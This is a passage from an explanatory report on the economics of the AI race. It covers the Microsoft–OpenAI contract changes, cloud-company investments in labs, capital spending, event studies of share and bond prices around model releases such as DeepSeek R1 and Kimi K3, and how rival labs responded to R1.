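| Subject | Earlier terms | Terms since April 2026 |
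|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | Mainly through Microsoft's cloud | Through any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A reported 20% of revenue | The same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its revenue from selling access to OpenAI's models | None |
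| If OpenAI reaches AGI | Microsoft could lose access to the technology | No effect on payments |

Under the old clause in the last row, Microsoft had reason to fear OpenAI's success, because it could have lost its access if OpenAI built a system that outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". The Information reported a $38 billion cap on OpenAI's payments, as GeekWire noted during the trial.

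OpenAI has become one of Microsoft's largest sources of revenue. It accounted for $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices combined. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) puts revenue from OpenAI in the year to June at $24.1 billion, nearly twice what Microsoft had invested by 2023. Microsoft's profit is smaller, because it has to pay to build and run the data centres that OpenAI uses. Its stake in OpenAI has shrunk from about 27% after the restructuring of October 2025 to 24%.

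### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Google, which already owned part of the company, agreed to invest up to $2 billion the following month. Both compete with Microsoft in cloud computing, and at the time neither could offer its customers OpenAI's models.

These stakes, which came ten and eleven months after ChatGPT, may have been partly a response to it, but they were also a response to Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had run its research on Amazon's cloud until 2016, paying $10 million for $50 million of computing, and Microsoft won it away by offering to donate the same amount of computing. Once Microsoft also held exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, a cloud company that wanted a frontier model had to build one or find another lab, and Google did both.

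Amazon's later behaviour supports this explanation. The April 2026 terms cleared the way for a $50 billion arrangement between Amazon and OpenAI, so Amazon now has ties to both labs. Amazon is unlikely to have made that deal if it had chosen Anthropic to defeat OpenAI, but the deal makes sense if it wanted good models to sell. Either way, Anthropic got the money and computing power to train larger models, so the effect on the race is similar. But if Microsoft's exclusive rights prompted the stakes, a lab that shows a model without selling exclusive access to it would not have the same effect.

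### What venture investors paid for OpenAI

Microsoft supplied most of the money in OpenAI's first commercial round. If its $1 billion was 85% of the total, other investors put in about $176 million. Nadella testified that other potential backers had declined to invest (Quartz, 2026).

Venture investors became interested in OpenAI before ChatGPT's release. In 2021 existing shareholders sold OpenAI stock to buyers including Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global Management at a valuation of nearly $20 billion. By January 2023 OpenAI was discussing a valuation of $29 billion, and Fortune described investors "clamoring" to invest even though they were demanding profits from other highly valued start-ups. OpenAI was losing a lot of money and forecast revenue of $1 billion by 2024.

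The valuation had risen by $9 billion, or 45%. That simple comparison probably understates the effect of the news about AI, because rising interest rates made investors pay less for start-ups in general during 2022. A difference-in-differences estimate corrects for this with the same kind of subtraction as in the invented case of Birch and Cedar:

effect = (AI after − AI before) − (others after − others before)

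The table applies this to OpenAI. The company's two valuations are real, but the changes in other start-ups' value are assumptions, included to show how much the result depends on the comparison.

| Assumed change at other start-ups | OpenAI's expected value without AI news | Estimated effect of AI news |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $20 billion | $9 billion |
| 25% fall | $15 billion | $14 billion |
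| 50% fall | $10 billion | $19 billion |

In the middle row, the estimate is 45 − (−25) = 70 percentage points, compared with 45 without the correction. But the calculation can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other news between 2021 and January 2023, which included OpenAI's image generators, the private demonstrations of GPT-4 and the talks with Microsoft. If the $29 billion includes Microsoft's new $10 billion, investors valued the existing company at $19 billion, slightly less than in 2021. The estimated effect in the middle row would fall from $14 billion to $4 billion.

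The same subtraction has further problems when used to estimate ChatGPT's effect on venture funding as a whole by comparing AI companies with all other sectors.

Higher interest rates hurt start-ups most when their profits are far in the future, and they make it harder to raise money for factories or laboratories than for a small software team. If the other sectors have more start-ups that are vulnerable to higher rates, they would have lost funding relative to AI even if no chatbot had been released.

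Companies also change their labels. Suppose an accounting-software firm adds a chatbot, starts calling itself an AI company and raises $50 million it would have raised anyway. The AI total rises by $50 million and the total for other sectors falls by $50 million, so the estimate rises by $100 million even though total investment hasn't changed. If an investor really does move $50 million from a biotechnology company to an AI lab, the estimate also rises by $100 million, twice the actual shift.

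Very large rounds can distort estimates of how investors respond to a release. A database that counts Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as venture funding in 2023 will show a huge rise in AI investment just after ChatGPT, although the two companies had been negotiating that sum since the summer of 2022. The simplest remedy is to make the estimate with and without the largest rounds. If the effect disappears without them, only a few corporate partners, not ordinary venture investors, changed their behaviour.

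Counting deals as well as dollars would also help, because one very large round can raise the dollar total sharply but counts as only one deal. Monthly data would help even more. Venture deals take weeks or months to negotiate, so ChatGPT could not have caused a rise that began in December 2022, but it could have caused one that began in the spring of 2023.

### New labs

Several new companies set out to train frontier models after ChatGPT's release. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and former researchers from DeepMind and Meta started Mistral AI in Paris the same year. Two of OpenAI's leaders left to found competitors. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

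A release can attract money to such founders without teaching them much. Sutskever and Murati already knew how OpenAI trained its models, and the founders of Mistral had worked on large models at their former employers. They needed investors willing to pay for chips years before any profit. ChatGPT's users were evidence of a market, so news of demand is a more plausible cause of this wave than news that the technology was feasible. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, additional teams raise the risk of disaster, so the new labs could affect safety as well as competition.

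Musk had a grievance as well as an opportunity. He texted Altman in late 2022 that the Microsoft investment was "a bait and switch", according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*. At the trial, a lawyer asked him whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own, Grok, a technique known as distillation. Musk first called this a general practice in the industry and, when pressed, answered "Partly."

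Spending on Elon Musk's AI projects now rivals that of the largest technology companies. SpaceX, which is expanding the Colossus data centres that xAI started in Tennessee, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to the Financial Times, cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

### Capital expenditure by the four largest spenders

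Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend far more on data centres and chips than any of them has invested in an AI lab. Their combined capital expenditure was about $250 billion in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which tracks their forecasts, reports that in October 2026 they expected to spend $720–740 billion that year.

| Month of the forecast for 2026 (in $ billion) | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
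|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 175–185 | 200 | 115–135 | Over 140 (estimate) | Over 640 |
| July | 195–205 | 220 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| October | 195–205 | 220 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their spending for the first nine months at over $515 billion. The Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* gives a lower figure, $496.7 billion, probably because it includes only purchases of property and equipment and leaves out some leases. Not all of this money goes to AI, since Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses.

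These totals are hard to tie to particular releases. The forecasts rose by roughly $80 billion between January and July 2026, a period that included both Mythos Preview and Kimi K3, but companies also reported two rounds of quarterly results in those months, with new information about sales. Spending is also delayed by construction, because a company has to find land, power and chips before it can spend most of the money. Forecasts can also change for reasons unrelated to rivals' models. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

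Revenue explains more, at least for the three companies that sell cloud computing. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39% to $46 billion and Azure's by 48% to $33.2 billion. Google's grew about twice as fast as Azure's, to $30.7 billion. These growth rates imply that their combined cloud revenue was nearly $40 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025.

Over the same year the four companies' quarterly capital expenditure rose by about $96 billion. The gap means that current sales alone can't account for the spending. Managers must also expect much higher sales later, or fear lacking capacity that a competitor has. This doesn't prove that the companies are overspending, because a data centre earns money for many years and Meta uses its own for advertising and social media.

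Some of the revenue also comes from labs that these companies helped to finance. OpenAI's $10 billion would be about 30% of Azure's quarterly revenue if it were all for cloud services, but Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of that money is a share of OpenAI's sales. OpenAI's purchases depend partly on funding from its investors. If they lost confidence, both Microsoft's sales and the value of its stake in OpenAI would fall.

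The four companies have less money to spare for construction. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations produced $144.3 billion more cash than they spent on property and equipment. A year later the surplus was $1.3 billion, because spending had grown by 93% and operating cash by only 24%. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, after spending over $66 billion on them in the same months of 2025. Together with the software company Oracle, the four sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

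Customers still want more AI. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 73% of 180 senior technology executives surveyed at large American companies in the summer of 2026 expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year, and none planned a cut. Professional investors are more doubtful. In a Bank of America survey that November, only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, and 52% expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut within six months. The bank estimated that such companies might spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash coming in.

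## How share and bond prices moved at model releases

Share prices react to news within minutes, long before a company can change its spending plans. They therefore give an early measure of how investors expect a release to affect profits, as long as researchers can separate the release's effect from everything else that moved prices at the time. Event studies try to do this by comparing an asset's return around the release date with the return expected without the release.

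### Working out an abnormal return

Most event studies start from a market model. Researchers take a share's daily returns from before the event and estimate how the share usually moves with the whole market:

expected return = a + b × market return

Here b is the share's sensitivity to the market, and a is its average return on days when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Researchers add up the daily abnormal returns over a chosen period around the event, called the window.

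Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17.0% between the close of trading on Friday 24 January 2025 and the close on Monday 27 January, a week after DeepSeek released R1. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. Assume that a is zero and that Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the market, so that b is 2:

expected return = 2 × (−1.5%) = −3.0%

abnormal return = −17.0% − (−3.0%) = −14.0%

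Monday was the only trading day in the window, so its abnormal return is also the total for the window. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of how Bluesky users discussed R1, puts Nvidia's loss at roughly $590 billion of market value. Assuming a sensitivity (b) of 2, about $490 billion of that was abnormal. The guessed value of b matters little for such a large fall, since the abnormal return would be −15.5% if b were 1 and −12.5% if it were 3.

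The S&P 500 is an imperfect baseline because it includes Nvidia. If Nvidia made up 6% of the index, its fall caused about one percentage point of the index's 1.5% drop. In that case, the other companies fell by about 0.5% on average, and Nvidia's abnormal return was nearer −16%.

Researchers also check whether an abnormal return is unusual for that share. If Nvidia's abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 3% a day, a fall of 14% was almost five times that and very unlikely to be due to chance.

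### Windows, leaks and other news

A longer window includes more random movement. If daily abnormal returns are independent, their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days. Nvidia's daily standard deviation of 3% would become 3% × √31, or about 17%, over 31 trading days, so a researcher using that window couldn't distinguish a 14% fall from noise.

But a short window can miss the reaction. DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, when American markets were closed. A three-day window starting on the Tuesday would have ended before Nvidia's shares fell sharply. Taboga notes that prices moved mainly after usage figures and outside analyses of R1 had circulated. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) uses the six trading days up to 28 January, when American Google searches for DeepSeek peaked. Researchers can't just place the window around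 the biggest fall, because they would find a big fall whether or not the release caused it.

Leaks can also make event studies understate a release's effect. Suppose a release would raise a share's value by 10%, and investors already think it 80% likely. The share will have risen by about 8% beforehand, leaving only about 2% for an event study to measure on the day itself. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5. The odds in a betting market on which week it would be released began to move four days before the launch, and information about how good the model would be had been trickling out for months.

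Other news can also move prices around a model release. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, when companies were already worried about tariffs. Zhao therefore repeated his analysis with companies that had talked about tariffs in place of those that had talked about generative AI, and found no significant effect.

Chou, Chen and He found in *OpenAI's technological announcements* that Taiwanese AI shares beat those of similar companies around OpenAI's announcements, and that the gap was wider when measured over longer windows. Investors may have needed time to understand the announcements. But if AI shares were rising faster than others throughout the period, the gap would have widened around almost any date.

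### ChatGPT and the companies that might use it

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) studied employers whose staff do work that ChatGPT could speed up. They used one of OpenAI's models to rate 19,265 job tasks by whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time needed without lowering quality. They combined these ratings with data from online staff profiles to score listed American companies, then sorted them into five groups.

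*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) finds that in the two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the stocks most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by over 0.4% a day, or about 5% in total. By the end of March 2023, the gap had passed 9%.

Some exposed companies did not gain. Publishing and computing shares rose while finance and transport shares fell, and in real estate the most exposed companies did worse than the others. Eisfeldt and her co-authors suggest that in some industries investors expected new competitors to use AI to displace existing companies.

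The exposed companies also tended to have few physical assets and high share prices relative to their assets. Such companies are often sensitive to interest rates, so news about rates in the same two weeks could explain part of the gap.

Terada (2025), in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, tested Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft separately and found that ChatGPT's release had no statistically significant effect on any of their share prices. This is compatible with the gains at exposed companies, because Eisfeldt and her co-authors asked how much a company might save by using a chatbot, while Terada's five companies might also sell one or lose business to one. Alphabet, for example, could need fewer staff but lose searches to ChatGPT. If investors expected the two effects to cancel out, its share price would not change.

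An effect on a single share is also harder to detect. If the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% a day, the standard deviation over ten days is 6.3%, and a researcher would need a move of more than 12% to be reasonably confident of an effect. A portfolio of hundreds of companies varies much less because many of their random movements cancel out, so a 5% gap can be detectable.

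Terada concludes that OpenAI mainly complements the big technology companies rather than competing directly with them. His result for ChatGPT doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a statistically insignificant result doesn't mean there was no effect. Also, nobody knew on launch day how popular ChatGPT would become. By February 2023, investors were worried enough about Google's position that Alphabet's shares fell sharply after one error by Bard.

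Later deals better support Terada's conclusion. Microsoft's shares rose significantly when it put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Edge browser, and Apple's did when it added the technology to the iPhone's operating system. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI had no such effect, which he attributes to investors balancing the costs against the benefits. A simpler possibility for the $10 billion deal is that investors had already allowed for it, since the press had reported the talks three months earlier.

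### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

AI companies choose their own release dates, which may coincide with other events that affect their shares. An unexpected ruling by Italy's privacy regulator makes ChatGPT's effect on share prices easier to isolate. On 31 March 2023, the regulator ruled that ChatGPT violated data protection law, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the Italian companies most exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by about 9%, and the effect was largest for small and young companies. Shares in Expert.AI, a data-analysis company that had built GPT into its product, fell about 8% on the day the ban was announced.

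The loss is too large to be the value of four weeks' use of a chatbot. For a company priced at 15 times its annual profit, 9% of its value equals about 16 months of profit. Some staff could also get round the block with software that hid their location. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that investors still feared stricter privacy rules. The 9% loss therefore probably includes the expected cost of future regulation as well as the value of the tool.

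The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. Bertomeu and his co-authors suggest that Italy's ban on ChatGPT may have protected large listed companies from smaller rivals that were using it to catch up. An event study that compares exposed companies with others can show which group did worse, but not whether a technology made the average company more valuable.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

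Taboga found that the S&P 500 fell by the same amount around each of the two Chinese releases, but different companies had the largest losses.

| Share or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
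| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | No price | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No price | −35.1% |

Analysts' forecasts for chip sales assumed that training and running a frontier model would remain very expensive. If DeepSeek could train and run R1 for a small fraction of the usual cost, those forecasts were too high, and so were the valuations of the companies that supplied the chips. Meta's gain fits this explanation, because Meta buys chips and doesn't sell computing to other companies.

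K3 added one more supplier at the existing price, which mattered most to labs selling similar models. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weights model on a widely used index, and MiniMax's M3 was the only open model that accepted images and video directly.

Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish open-weights models, but none fell more than 1.3%, and Xiaomi rose 3.9%. In Taboga's view, these companies were safer because they also control assets such as cloud infrastructure, hardware and customer relationships that let them make money from AI even if models become cheap.

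The contrast is more convincing for chip companies than for labs. With the same assumed sensitivity of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was −14.0% after R1 but only −1.6% after K3, which is well within ordinary noise over two trading days. But Taboga has no January 2025 share prices for Zhipu or MiniMax, so he can't show that investors treated specialised Chinese labs differently after R1 than after K3. Those labs' shares might have fallen sharply after R1 too.

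Taboga calls all these returns descriptive. He does not adjust them for market movements, and he chose the windows by following market commentary. Both windows came during an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip shares for other reasons. The releases could also have lowered prices by more than the observed falls, because good news elsewhere could have offset part of their effect.

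Demand for chips grew in the year after R1's release, although investors had apparently feared it would shrink. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use of AI models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, grew about fourteenfold between January 2025 and January 2026. Taboga explains this by the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Nvidia might still have sold even more without R1.

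### Companies that gained from R1

Cheaper AI benefits the companies that buy it, though it hurts some that sell it. Zhao counted how often American companies mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024, before R1 appeared, leaving out companies that supply AI models or the hardware for them. Over the six trading days, the 733 companies with high exposure by this measure gained about 1.2% relative to the others, which he estimates was worth $200.4 billion in total. Providers of generative AI and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

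The gain was larger at companies that were short of money and at those with more to fear from a leak of confidential information. R1's open weights could explain both patterns, since a company can run such a model on its own computers without paying OpenAI for each request or sending it any data.

Part of the gain could have come from investors who sold chip shares and moved the money into other companies without expecting higher profits from them. That would usually produce a temporary rise, but Zhao found that exposed companies kept doing better over the following month. These companies were also more likely to tell investors that they were using open models or planned to. The paper is a preliminary draft. The $200 billion gain is only about a third of what Nvidia alone lost in one day.

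### Averages over many releases

Studies of a single release can't fully separate its effect on prices from the effect of other news. Averaging over dozens of releases helps, because unrelated news should raise prices on some dates and lower them on others.

Borri and colleagues collected 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 from other developers. They measured a company's exposure by how closely its share price had followed growth in AI use on OpenRouter over the previous 13 weeks. From the day one of the five leading developers released a model to five trading days later, the most exposed fifth of companies beat the least exposed fifth by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on share returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. Responses to the other 36 releases were smaller.

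Exposed shares also beat the least exposed by 0.343% in weeks without a frontier release, so about 0.4 points of the 1.7-percentage-point gap would be expected over six ordinary trading days. The gap began to open before the releases, which could reflect leaks or investors' growing optimism about AI.

"Exposed" here doesn't mean a company makes AI. The mobile-advertising company AppLovin had the highest exposure in the S&P 500 and the vaccine maker Moderna had the lowest, while high-technology companies averaged close to zero. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of global AI use and attracts many software developers, so its growth may be a poor guide to how most businesses use AI.

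*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a more targeted study, suggests that investors look closely at what each company sells. It examines 31 companies around several events connected with Anthropic in early 2026. Around 24 February, share prices fell most at companies whose revenue AI directly threatened by speeding up modernisation work. Trading roughly doubled at both the service vendors and the comparison companies, so heavy trading alone was a poor sign of which companies stood to lose. The study describes its results as exploratory because it covers so few companies.

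### Bond yields after open and closed releases

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by paying today's price and holding the bond until repayment, so yields fall when bond prices rise. Yields are useful here because bondholders' returns don't depend on which AI company wins, and because long-term yields partly reflect what investors expect for the whole economy.

People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon. If a release convinced investors that AI would soon bring either great abundance or human extinction, they should want fewer bonds, and long-term yields should rise.

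*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US bond yields fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. The sample had 15 release dates from five labs, according to MIT Sloan, which wrongly describes the fall in yields as a fall in bond prices.

In the economists' model, lower yields mean that investors expected slower growth in consumption or thought extreme outcomes (abundance or extinction) less likely. According to Björkegren's summary, the releases together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average was about 4.25%. If the second explanation accounts for the whole drop, investors cut their estimate of the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 3 percentage points. Meanwhile, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were moving their expected dates for AGI earlier.

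Almost all the models in that sample were closed, meaning the labs kept the weights private. Björkegren extended the sample to 24 closed and 23 open-weights releases between late 2022 and 2025. He measured yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Across all 47 releases, the average effect was close to zero.

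The 47 windows of 31 days total 1,457 trading days, about twice as many as there were in the whole period, so they overlap heavily. Björkegren used a regression that assumes the effects of overlapping releases add up to estimate the average contribution of each type of release. He also repeated the analysis 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. The gap between open and closed releases was larger than chance would normally produce. The rise around open releases was less certain, and in one version of the test it looked much like the results from random dates.

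Open models in the sample were usually weaker than closed ones, and many came from China. Björkegren found that neither a model's performance nor its country of origin explained the pattern. One possible explanation is that open models encourage ordinary companies to borrow to build their own AI systems, which would raise interest rates. Investors might also think open models make rapid growth or catastrophe more likely, though open and closed models use similar technology.

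Much of the movement came in the seven trading days before a release, and yields then levelled off. Leaks could explain this, but so could other economic news from those days. With fewer than 50 releases, the bond results are too fragile to show whether investors expect AI to cause a boom or a disaster.

### Why prices don't measure rivals' speed

Prices best show which companies investors expect to gain or lose. They don't show how fast those companies will work, because a share price depends on expected profit, and a company can speed up while becoming less profitable.

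Suppose a release threatens two invented companies, Elm and Fir, each worth $100 billion. Elm does nothing, and investors expect it to lose $10 billion in profits. Fir spends $6 billion to launch its own model six months early, so it loses only $4 billion in profits from sales. Both companies' shares fall by 10%, even though only Fir is racing to release a model.

Share prices can fall while the AI race speeds up. Chip shares fell in January 2025 after the release of DeepSeek's R1, because investors feared that AI companies would need less hardware. Yet the four largest spenders on data centres raised their capital expenditure by over 60% that year. Anyone using Nvidia's share price to predict R1's effect on the race would have expected spending to slow.

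OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important rivals, had no ordinary listed shares in either of Taboga's windows. For K3, he used contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges that let traders bet on the labs' future value. These contracts fell by 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic, but they may have few traders, so their prices are a rough guide at best.

A price change can still affect how fast a lab works by making it easier or harder to raise money. After its shares fell 35.1%, Zhipu would have had to sell about 54% more new shares to raise the same sum. In the days after it released K3, Moonshot AI was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. K3's release may therefore have made it easier for Moonshot to pay for its next model and harder for Zhipu.

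## What rival labs changed after DeepSeek R1

Some rival labs responded to DeepSeek's R1 by cutting prices, publishing model weights or adopting similar training methods. The largest kept buying more computing power, even though investors had sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 because they feared that AI labs would need fewer chips.

### Performance, price and method

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI had announced its own reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier. DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares the two on tests including these:

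| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily use o1 from mainland China. The research group Epoch AI counted 11 scores for both o1 and R1 and found o1 ahead on six. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* adds that o1 was probably slightly better overall, since labs tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well.

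DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, and the same for o1, according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. At those prices, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost about 32 cents with o1 and just over 1 cent with R1.

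Epoch AI attributes most of this gap to OpenAI's profit margin. In *DeepSeek Debates*, the chip-industry analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) also thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. If both are right, OpenAI could have matched much of the price cut by accepting less profit, without any technical advance.

DeepSeek also published its training method. It started from V3, a general model it had released in December 2024, and had the model write 16 answers to each question. A program checked the answers, using known results for mathematics and test cases for code. Each answer then received a score relative to the other 15:

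score = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so right answers score about 1.7 standard deviations above the average and wrong ones about 0.6 below. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. R1-Zero, an experimental version, learned to reason through this training without any worked solutions written by people, and its average on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek added further training for R1 itself, partly because R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

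Other researchers could start copying R1 immediately. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), dated two weeks after the release, cites a project called Open R1 and a reasoning experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and 8,000 examples. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning, to train six smaller models built on open weights from two rivals, Alibaba and Meta.

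### What the training figures leave out

DeepSeek calculated its costs by pricing each hour on an Nvidia H800 chip at $2. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the first three rows below, and a later version of the R1 paper gives the fourth.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training of V3 | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training V3 to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
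| Final training of V3 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Turning V3 into R1 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

The $5.9 million total excludes staff, earlier research and experiments on other designs. It also covers only the hours the chips were used, although a lab that owns its chips has to buy them first. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, in servers that cost $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. V3's main training run used 2,048 chips for less than two months. The $5.9 million is therefore roughly the cost of renting enough chips to repeat the successful runs, while the $1.6 billion covers servers also used to serve customers, run experiments and trade shares.

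DeepSeek's figures are credible for the work they cover. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used existing scaling laws to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. V3 still needed far less computing than some rival models. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1-405B, which did not outperform V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

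Part of that efficiency was predictable. Patel and his co-authors cite estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year. V3 appeared seven months after OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model people often compared it with. At that rate, DeepSeek would have needed only about 45% of the computation a lab would have needed to match GPT-4o when GPT-4o launched.

Rivals also had some notice. DeepSeek had published V3's cost almost four weeks before R1, and an earlier preview of R1 had displayed its reasoning. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article about the preview, reported DeepSeek's promise to release the full model openly. But the $294,000 figure was not in the original R1 paper, so no lab could have reacted to it in January 2025.

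### OpenAI

On 27 January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman praised what R1 could do for its price and promised "we will pull up some releases", in a post quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. This is unusually direct evidence of a race effect, because the head of a rival lab announced a schedule change in response to a named model. But he didn't say which releases he meant.

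BGR guessed that Altman meant o3, o1's successor. OpenAI had shown o3 and a smaller version, o3-mini, in December 2024, when Altman planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and o3 shortly afterwards. OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January and o3 in April. Neither came early, so Altman's promise to release models sooner is better evidence of his intentions than of faster releases.

OpenAI made o3-mini available to free ChatGPT users, which it had not done with o1. Altman announced this on 23 January, three days after DeepSeek began offering R1 in a free chatbot. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to R1, but the company had designed o3-mini to be cheap to run and might have offered it free anyway. It also charged businesses $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $12 for the earlier o1-mini.

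There is better evidence that R1 influenced OpenAI's decision to show more of its models' reasoning. R1 displayed its intermediate steps, while ChatGPT users saw only a brief summary of o1's. On 31 January, Altman said on Reddit that OpenAI would show a more detailed version, and he credited R1 with changing the company's view. OpenAI made the change the following week, but it still did not show the full reasoning, which rivals could have used as training material, a method that had just worked well for DeepSeek's smaller models.

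In the same session, Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over openness, but he added that not all his colleagues agreed and that openness was not the company's highest priority. On 31 March he announced an open-weights model, saying OpenAI had considered one for a long time. OpenAI postponed it twice, the second time for more safety tests, and released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August. R1 probably made the project a higher priority, but DeepSeek was not the only source of pressure, since Meta and Alibaba had been publishing capable models for years. The second delay shows that OpenAI was willing to wait for safety tests even while responding to a competitor.

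### Meta and Google

Meta had more reason than OpenAI to worry about a better open model, because it gave away its Llama models and wanted developers to build on them. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) described Meta as alarmed. The Information reported in January that Meta had set up four "war rooms" where engineers studied how DeepSeek had cut its costs, what data it might have used and how Llama could change. Zuckerberg told investors on 29 January that Meta was still digesting DeepSeek's innovations and hoped to adopt some of them.

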